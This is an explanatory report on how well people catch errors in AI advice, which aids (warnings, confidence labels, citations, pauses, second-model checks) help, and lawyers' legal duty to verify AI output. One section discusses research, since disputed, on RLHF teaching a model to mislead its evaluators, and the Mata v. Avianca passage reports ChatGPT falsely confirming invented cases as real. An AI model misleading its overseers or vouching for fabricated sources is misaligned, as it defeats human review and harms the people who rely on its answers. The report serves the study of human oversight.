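Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8 to 20. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, citing evidence for and against each, choosing the best one, and proposing sensible next steps. On the choice of the main diagnosis alone, the group given error-free recommendations scored 90.5% and the other group scored 76.1%.

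The 73.3% is an average over all six cases, three of which came with sound advice. If physicians in the second group matched the first group's overall score of 84.9% on those three, they must have scored about 62% on the three with flawed advice. The flawed advice would then have lowered their scores on those cases by about 23 points. The physicians didn't simply copy the errors, though, or their scores would have been much lower.

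In this trial, much of the problem remained after 20 hours of training. That doesn't show that training is ineffective, as is sometimes concluded, because every participant had received it and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT. The same university has since run a trial with 72 physicians to test whether a behavioural nudge helps.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The researchers planted no errors. The ranking improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, and both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but they apparently could not tell whether their ranking had improved.

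Expertise may also fade if people stop practising. In colonoscopies done without AI, 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI came into routine use there, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since the mix of patients or the season could also explain the drop.

### Does training make models more convincing when they are wrong?

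Developers might unintentionally make errors harder to catch through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods of post-training. RLHF trains a model to maximise a reward based on people's judgments of its answers. If those people can't always tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training will reward both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave skilled evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each of a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. They compared the model before and after RLHF, counting false approvals only on items that both versions got wrong. After RLHF, the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the code, although the model had not become better at the tasks.

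This often-cited result now looks doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. On the programming problems, for instance, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not from human judgments. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no support for the original claim, though they concede that their evidence "is not comprehensive". The worry is still reasonable, since the incentive exists wherever fallible people supply the reward, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

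### What review does to a 5% error rate

Review can fail to improve an output much even when reviewers reject some of the errors, because they reject right answers too. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $a_w$ the share of wrong answers that a reviewer accepts, and $a_r$ the share of right answers that she accepts. The error rate among the answers she accepts is

$$q' = \frac{q\,a_w}{q\,a_w + (1-q)\,a_r}$$

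If a reviewer behaved like the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment and checked 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, she would accept about 40 of the wrong answers and 881 of the 950 right ones. Of the 921 answers she accepted, 4.3% would be wrong, compared with 5% before her review. She would also reject about seven right answers for each wrong one she caught.

The same calculation for all three experiments gives a range:

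| Experiment and condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate after review (5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% | 4.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 5.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 4.6% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 3.2% |

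Under time pressure, review appears to make results slightly worse, though the difference between the two acceptance rates could be due to chance. Even in the best condition, the error rate is still nearly two-thirds of the original.

### When errors are rare

The calculation assumes that people would accept the same share of right answers, and the same share of wrong ones, when 5% of answers are wrong as they did when half were. That is unlikely, because people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

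Attention also fades with time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Riley, who showed in 1997 that people who monitor a system and step in only when something goes wrong become less vigilant. A reviewer of a good model is in that position, since she might read dozens of correct answers between errors.

If the rarity of errors led the reviewer to accept 99% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, review would lower a 5% error rate only to 4.8%. The 4.3% figure therefore probably overstates how many errors reviewers catch. But she would also reject only about 10 right answers in 1,000, instead of 69.

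Nobody seems to have tested how well people catch errors when they spend weeks reviewing a chatbot that is wrong one time in a hundred. The closest evidence comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, which assigned 105,934 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76).

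The Swedish result shows that people and AI together can do well with rare targets, but not that the radiologists caught the AI's errors. The combination could do better simply because the AI flagged cancers that two people would have missed, and these could outweigh any that readers missed because the AI didn't flag them. The system also marked findings on an image, which a radiologist can inspect in seconds, while a chatbot's argument takes longer to assess.

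### How far the experiments apply to ordinary use

In the main experiments, errors were far more common than in current products:

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the advice | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 | GPT-4o with hidden instructions | About half |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 | Researchers, presented as AI | 4 of 7 scored claims |
| Trial in Pakistan | 44 | GPT-4o, with errors planted for one group | 3 of 6 cases in that group |
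| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | Researchers, presented as AI | 12 of 40 |

Researchers plant many errors because they would otherwise need thousands of answers to observe a few. The acceptance rates are therefore better evidence of how people respond to an error in front of them than of how much damage AI does in practice. People certainly meet fewer errors at work than in these tests, and because they tend to miss more when errors are rare, they may well catch a smaller share.

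The stakes were also low. Participants in the puzzle and emissions experiments had at most small sums to gain, and no patient's treatment depended on the physicians' or radiologists' answers. People may take more care when a mistake matters, and one trial in real consultations gives some support for this. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which the researchers take as strong evidence that the physicians hadn't copied the chatbot's assessments. But this is little evidence that they caught errors, because the notes would also look alike if the physicians ignored the chatbot, or if it agreed with what they would have written.

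The two studies with experts and the code-review experiment had between 27 and 44 participants each. All three found an effect in the same direction, and the harm in the Pakistani trial was too large to be due to chance, but the studies were too small to estimate the effect's size precisely. The larger experiments used members of the public on short tasks.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The researchers chose which errors to plant, though, so a newer model would have delivered them in much the same way. A bigger difference is that the obvious mistakes have presumably disappeared first, so the errors newer models still make resemble the broken accounting rule more than the swapped digits. People have also had two more years of using chatbots, which may have made them better or worse at judging when to trust them.

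*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI at work. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard measures in medicine, such as how often clinicians accept the AI's advice, don't capture when the AI is useful to them.

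### Is it reasonable to defer to the AI?

A good objection to all of this is that following an adviser without much scrutiny is sensible if it is usually right, and right more often than you are. An experiment that secretly makes the adviser unreliable will then make sensible people look foolish. Shaw and Nave accept part of this objection, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy where the system is statistically superior.

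The paper's results support the reply more strongly than its text suggests. Although the chatbot in the first experiment was wrong half the time, participants with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. Good advice helped more than bad advice hurt, so if people had kept using the chatbot in the same way, access to it would have helped on average until it was wrong about 64% of the time.

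Participants also introduced errors when they overrode the chatbot. Each puzzle has one right answer, so a participant who rejected it had to give a wrong one. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 50 errors, a person who accepts everything ends up with those 50. A person who reviews as the participants did lets 40 errors through, fixes about 7 of the 10 she rejects, and replaces 69 right answers with wrong ones. She ends up with about 112 errors, more than twice as many. At these rates, overriding reduces errors only if the chatbot is wrong more than about a third of the time.

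Physicians may lose accuracy by overriding AI too. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but some may have dismissed correct suggestions. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported on by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also tends to be better than people and AI together.

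Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out efficient delegation as an explanation for why people follow AI advice. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them answer "I don't know". The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of these questions wrong, so relying on it could not be efficient.

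In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the chatbot and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the second, where the researchers had prepared the wrong answers in advance, people declined 44% of the time without the chatbot and 3% with it. In the third, people with the chatbot answered correctly 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it. The pattern was much the same when the advice appeared unasked, as it does above the results of many search engines.

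Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants earned $0.10 for a right answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one, those who could consult the chatbot did so less often and gave more right answers. Declining a question cost nothing, but in the third experiment they still declined only 2% of the questions and got 17% right, losing an average of more than 6 cents a question.

This design doesn't fully defeat the reply, because the participants had no way of knowing that the advice was bad. Someone whose chatbot has been reliable for a year has some reason to believe what it says about a film. Fok and Weld propose judging a person's strategy instead of its outcome, and by that test many of these participants were reasonable but unlucky. Marcoccia and colleagues have shown that an available answer makes people stop saying "I don't know", and that this leaves them much worse off when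 the answer is wrong, but not that the habit is bad overall with advisers as good as people usually have. They report that three newer models often got these questions right, though all three failed on the hardest.

The reply is strongest where reviewers have only their own judgment to compare with the model's, as in the puzzles and the film questions. It is much weaker for the experiments in which people had evidence to check the output against. The crowdworkers in the emissions study had the table and the rules, and their whole task was to check the figure. They missed 69% of the rule errors because they failed to see them, not because they had sensibly decided to trust a better adviser. The same is true of the programmers who misread the evidence of a defect. The physicians in Pakistan are a mixed case, because they had reference works and training in critical evaluation, but also good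 reason to think that ChatGPT usually gives sound advice.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants were about as confident when the chatbot's answer was wrong as when it was right. One would expect this of people who defer for good reason, but it also means that feeling sure is a poor guide to which answers need a second look. Confidence was still somewhat informative, as each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

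Some of the deference in that experiment is also hard to justify. Participants in the paid group learned after every puzzle whether their answer had been right, so those who followed bad advice soon had evidence against the chatbot. The group still accepted 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers, though seven puzzles gave them little time to learn.

Even when it is reasonable for a reviewer to defer to an AI system, doing so removes the safeguard that her review was meant to provide. A hospital that has a doctor approve every AI recommendation is counting on her to catch the bad ones, but AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that human review isn't always effective and consistent. If she accepts nearly everything because the system is usually right, the hospital's error rate is close to that of the system alone.

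Reviewers also need to know an adviser's record to decide how far to defer to it, and a single reviewer sees too few cases to work it out. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Its poor performance had gone unnoticed in routine use, where clinicians saw one patient's alert at a time.

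## Which aids help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

An aid is useful if it leads people to accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Few aids have clearly done this. The most promising either show the reader the evidence or flag the particular answers that are likely to be wrong. General warnings help little, and a model's explanation of its answer can make errors harder to catch.

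Suppose the letting agency has its staff review 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of them wrong, before tenants see them. Without help, the staff accept 80% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. The agency then tries two aids. One is a red banner reading "AI is often wrong" above every answer. The other is a marker shown only beside answers that cite a recently changed law.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
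|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 40 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 4.5% |
| Banner | 30 of 50 | 665 of 950 | 4.3% |
| Marker | 30 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 3.4% |

If a study counted only accepted errors, the two aids would score the same. But the banner makes the staff reject 190 more right answers to catch 10 more wrong ones, and the answers they accept are hardly more reliable than before. It makes the staff more suspicious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. That may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

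### Warnings

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both sides of this trade-off. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and then answered again. One group saw the plain advice. For the others, the researchers added a request to verify the information, highlighted the words the model had given a low probability, or had the advice argue for an answer without naming it.

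These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

| Aid | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Request to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Answer not named | 58% | 37% |

All three aids reduced reliance on wrong advice, but only the request to verify did so without reducing reliance on right advice. This result is surprisingly good for a single sentence and may not hold up. The improvement was barely statistically significant, came from one of twelve such comparisons, and did not recur with the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer.

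*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such warnings with a much easier task. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a picture of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. Its suggestion was wrong for ten of them, which all had the same 60–40 mix of colours. The table shows how often participants misdiagnosed those ten.

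| Experiment | Participants | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 175 | 29% | 13% | – |
| Second | 198 | 30% | 17% | – |
| Third | 243 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, one group read a warning that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another group read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct, and got 20% of the ten pictures wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the errors works better than stressing the accuracy, but the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance.

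In the first two experiments, the warnings appear to pass the test, since people who saw them did about as well as everyone else when the AI was right. But this was an easy version of the test, because anyone who looked at the picture could see the answer. The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and the warning made no clear difference while the AI was giving advice. People without the AI made almost no mistakes on these pictures, so people in the warned group were still following advice they could have seen was wrong.

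The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, participants who had used it without a warning still misjudged 24% of the pictures with that mix of colours, compared with 15% for those who had seen the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. The gap between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids it considered. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Specific warnings look more promising. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, they relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. For the tenant, the equivalent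 would be a note that the chatbot often gives the notice periods that applied before May 2026.

### What a model's probabilities reveal and its text hides

Unlike a warning that appears on every answer, a statement of confidence could help readers decide which answers to doubt, provided that the confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Models compute probabilities that contain some information about which answers are right, but readers see little of it.

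In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about an answer's reliability is lost between the model and the user. In their main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which participants did not see.

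They looked first at calibration. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Say a reader is 95% confident in 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which half are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10 = 25 percentage points. The participants' calibration error was much larger than the models' own, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they thought the models were right more often than they were.

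Confidence labels can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone decide which answers to check. This happens if a model is right 75% of the time and labels every answer "75% sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, and the participants scored 59% to 60%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

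The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and showed these to participants at random. To simulate a chatbot that hedges when it should, they kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's internal probability. Both gaps narrowed considerably, as participants could better tell which answers to doubt.

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and they could not look anything up during the experiment. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A good confidence signal is therefore more useful to the tenant, who can look up the rule, than it was to these participants.

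Even a model's internal probabilities are only a rough guide to whether its answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. A developer who withheld the model's least confident answers until its error rate fell to 5% would discard more than half of the correct ones. A reader who rejected every low-confidence answer would face the same loss.

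### Putting uncertainty into words, numbers and colours

The best result for hedged wording comes from a preregistered experiment with 404 people in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Participants answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. Those who saw it express uncertainty relied less on its wrong answers and gave more accurate answers themselves, especially when the wording was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"). Since their accuracy rose, they must have gained more by doubting wrong answers than they lost by doubting right ones. With a system that is rarely wrong, users could lose more than they gain. Microsoft's guide for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends such wording but cautions that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their own users.

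People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though percentages look more precise than words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to check it herself.

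Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a single chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Confidence labels, percentages and source icons shifted people's impressions only slightly, and the effect on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions rather than decisions, but it suggests that label design matters much less than people's difficulty in spotting errors.

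Highlighting improbable words to show users which part of an answer is doubtful can mislead them, because an improbable word is often not a false one. Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if it was below about 61%. In the earlier example of the tenant's question, the model gave the wrong answer, "four", a probability of 73% and the right answer, "two", a probability of 27%, so this scheme would have left "four" unmarked and coloured "two" red.

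In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. A second display showed the AI's uncertainty about each relationship stated in its answer. People who saw it clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's uncertainty ratings instead of checking the answer themselves.

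Highlighting important passages did not clearly help either. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) gave 338 people a correct or incorrect AI-generated text next to its source, with or without highlighting. People generally trusted the correct text more. Having the source may have helped, but the trial had no comparison group without it. Highlighting had no detectable effect on trust, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

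The clearest pattern in that trial was that the more people said they depended on generative AI, the less their trust differed between the correct text and the incorrect one, mainly because they trusted the incorrect text more. Highlighting did not change this. The trial did not manipulate dependency, so it can't show whether dependency weakens people's judgment or whether people who find such texts hard to judge come to depend on AI.

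### Explanations, passages and citations

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, as the drawn paths did in the maze experiments. Most chatbot explanations only give reasons, and a reader who can't assess the answer usually can't assess the reasons either. Blanchard and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. According to Warren and colleagues, participants in that study who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

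Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking AI output. They had 162 people judge 15 AI-generated statements about news articles on threatened animals. The statements covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

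The researchers reported how many statements people accepted and how many they judged correctly. If exactly 30% of the statements were wrong, those two figures imply the following acceptance rates:

| Support | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 |

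People given the explanation were more than twice as likely to accept wrong statements as people given the full article. Their overall accuracy was only slightly lower, at 81% compared with 86%, because they also rejected fewer right statements. They trusted the AI that had produced the statements more than the other groups did. People given the paragraphs spent 13 fewer seconds on each judgment and accepted fewer wrong statements, but they rejected more right ones, perhaps because the paragraph they needed was sometimes missing. For statements that drew on several parts of an article, people judged most accurately with the whole article.

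The explanations in this experiment were unusually misleading. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each statement and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify every statement, including the wrong ones. Participants therefore relied on a one-sided argument that they took for an independent review. A real check would presumably have done less harm. Still, a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is also one-sided, and the experiment shows how persuasive such an explanation can be even when people know that their whole task is to find mistakes.

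Citations have a different weakness, which is that the cited page may not support the claim. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. These products are long out of date, so the figures shouldn't be used as today's error rates. The audit method is still useful because it distinguishes sentences that lack support from links attached to the wrong sentence.

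Citations also make an answer look more credible to people who never open them. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people trusted a chatbot slightly more when its answer came with source icons than with a confidence percentage, even though they saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. Since users in the browser study almost never followed the chatbot's links, showing the relevant passage beside the claim is likely to help more than only linking to it. The passage has to be quoted from the source, because a model's paraphrase could repeat the original mistake.

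### Forced pauses

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In one common version, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such techniques, called "cognitive forcing functions", on decisions about nutrition and found that they reduced overreliance. Later researchers have built on this work.

Having people commit to an answer before they see advice can have limited benefit. In Bo and colleagues' study, which used logic questions, all participants had to do this, including those with no other aid, and they still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell how much higher the figure would have been.

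On the jar questions, leaving out the last step of the advice's calculation meant that people had to work out the answer themselves. The share who moved their estimate at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Many people seem to have decided that the calculation wasn't worth finishing. People who weren't shown the answer also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the original question, as people who were.

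A pause gives people time but no new evidence, so it helps most when they could have found the error by thinking. Thinking longer about "four weeks" would not have shown the tenant that the law had changed. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) combines the pause with evidence. Its system for food scientists shows the facts that a search has retrieved, and their sources, before it reveals the chatbot's answer. Six researchers tried it, and some traced a faulty answer back to a term that the search had misinterpreted. The study was too small to measure whether they caught more errors.

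### A signal about the case at hand

The most encouraging result for professionals comes from the trial with 72 physicians in Pakistan reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the physicians had training in AI, and each assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, which was meant to set their expectations. The second appeared with each case and combined a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy, averaged from the assessments of three models from different families.

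Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The gain is substantial, given that flawed recommendations had lowered scores by about 14 points in the same university's earlier trial. The comparison is rough because the two trials involved different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't establish that the cues pass the test. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians did about 15 points better on those and no worse on the sound ones, which would be an excellent result. But a green light could also have raised scores by persuading physicians to follow good advice they would otherwise have ignored. Since everyone in the treatment group received both cues, the trial can't show how much the light contributed. The general evidence on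 accuracy figures suggests that the light produced most of the gain.

The signal would also be harder to use in a clinic, where errors are rarer. If ten of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and a light turned red for eight of those ten and for 5% of the sound ones, it would turn red about 58 times, and about 50 of those recommendations would be fine. Physicians might learn to ignore it, as people do with other alarms. But a recommendation flagged red would have a 14% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% overall, and rechecking 58 recommendations is far more realistic than rechecking all 1,000.

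### Using one model to check another

The traffic light relied on AI models to catch another model's mistakes, which works less well when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a program flags the first model's answer whenever the second disagrees. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only two or three questions. The program will flag about 95 answers, half of them wrong, and about 0.3% of the rest will be wrong. If the second model is just as accurate but repeats 30 of the first one's errors, the program will flag only 40 answers, and 3.1% of the rest will be wrong.

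Different models share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That figure is not the share of errors a second model would miss, which also depends on how often both are wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Agreement between two leading chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Two models that learned from the same old web pages could both tell the tenant "four weeks". In the browser study, consulting other AI tools did not clearly help people when the chatbot was wrong.

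Besides giving a second answer, a model can look for faults in the first. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to criticise AI-written code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false bugs. Pairing a person with the critic comes closer to passing the test than most aids do, and it suits code well because a programmer can often confirm a reported bug by running the program.

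Machine checkers also have a form of automation bias. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models whether functions written in C and C++ had security flaws. They supplied notes from an automatic code-analysis tool along with the code. Some notes were true, but the researchers made others falsely report either that a necessary safety check was present or that an existing one was missing. They collected 16,572 verdicts from eleven model configurations.

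False reassurance lowered the detection of flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. This seems to be because a model told that a safety check is missing searches the code and often finds the check, whereas a model told that the check is present tends to accept this without looking. True notes improved accuracy by only about two points, so the tool offered little benefit for the risk.

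Telling the models to be careful was no more dependable than warning people. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points in the first set of tests but failed when Liu and Gao repeated it on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then show it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, and did no harm when they were true. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain could be due to chance.

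The letting agency could apply this by having one model draft an answer and a second model compare each claim with the current statute, without first reading the draft's explanation. The second model should check "no exceptions apply" as carefully as "this notice is invalid". But this comparison can find only errors detectable from the statute, and if the agency's copy is outdated, the second model would approve claims based on the old rule.

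Lee and colleagues found the same limit among the food scientists they studied, who could not verify information missing from both the search results and their own knowledge. In the tenant's case, the missing information includes facts about her tenancy that only she can supply. If two models give different notice periods, she still can't tell which is right unless one of the answers includes the current rule.

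## Does the law require the user to check?

Whether the law requires someone to check an AI system's output depends on who she is and what she does with it. Lawyers must verify what they put before a court, and judges can punish them for not doing so even if the error doesn't affect the outcome. Physicians must act as a competent colleague would, which sometimes requires checking the output independently. Ordinary consumers, such as the tenant, have no general duty to check, but may bear some or all of the loss if they rely on a wrong answer.

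### What lawyers must do

In American federal courts, the duty to check comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates generative AI. Anyone who signs, files or later argues from a court paper certifies that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The inquiry must give her grounds to believe that the legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. A lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up has usually broken the rule, because the case is not existing law.

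Judges do not punish every mistake. In January 2026 a federal court in California declined to sanction a lawyer for citing a criminal case that didn't exist. According to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of such decisions, the court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, an established research service, and found neither recklessness nor bad faith.

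The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the legal profession's ethical rules to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state writes its own binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has an AI tool summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has tested the tool on a sample and found its summaries accurate. But for anything that goes to a court, she must review the whole output and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a decision that binds the court. Managers must also set clear policies on AI and see that staff follow them.

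The English High Court set out a similar duty in *Ayinde* (June 2025), which dealt with two cases. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five non-existent cases against a London council. She denied having used AI to find them. The judges concluded that she had either used it or included the citations knowing they were false. They said either could justify contempt proceedings, but referred her to her regulator instead. In the second, the client had done the legal research himself with AI, and his solicitor filed it without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

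The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's research, including a client's, have the same duty. The court also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked.

### From one case to more than 2,000

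The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury lawsuit against an airline in New York. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it produced six cases that didn't exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. When the airline reported that it couldn't find the cases, the passenger's lawyers filed the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had promptly admitted the mistake.

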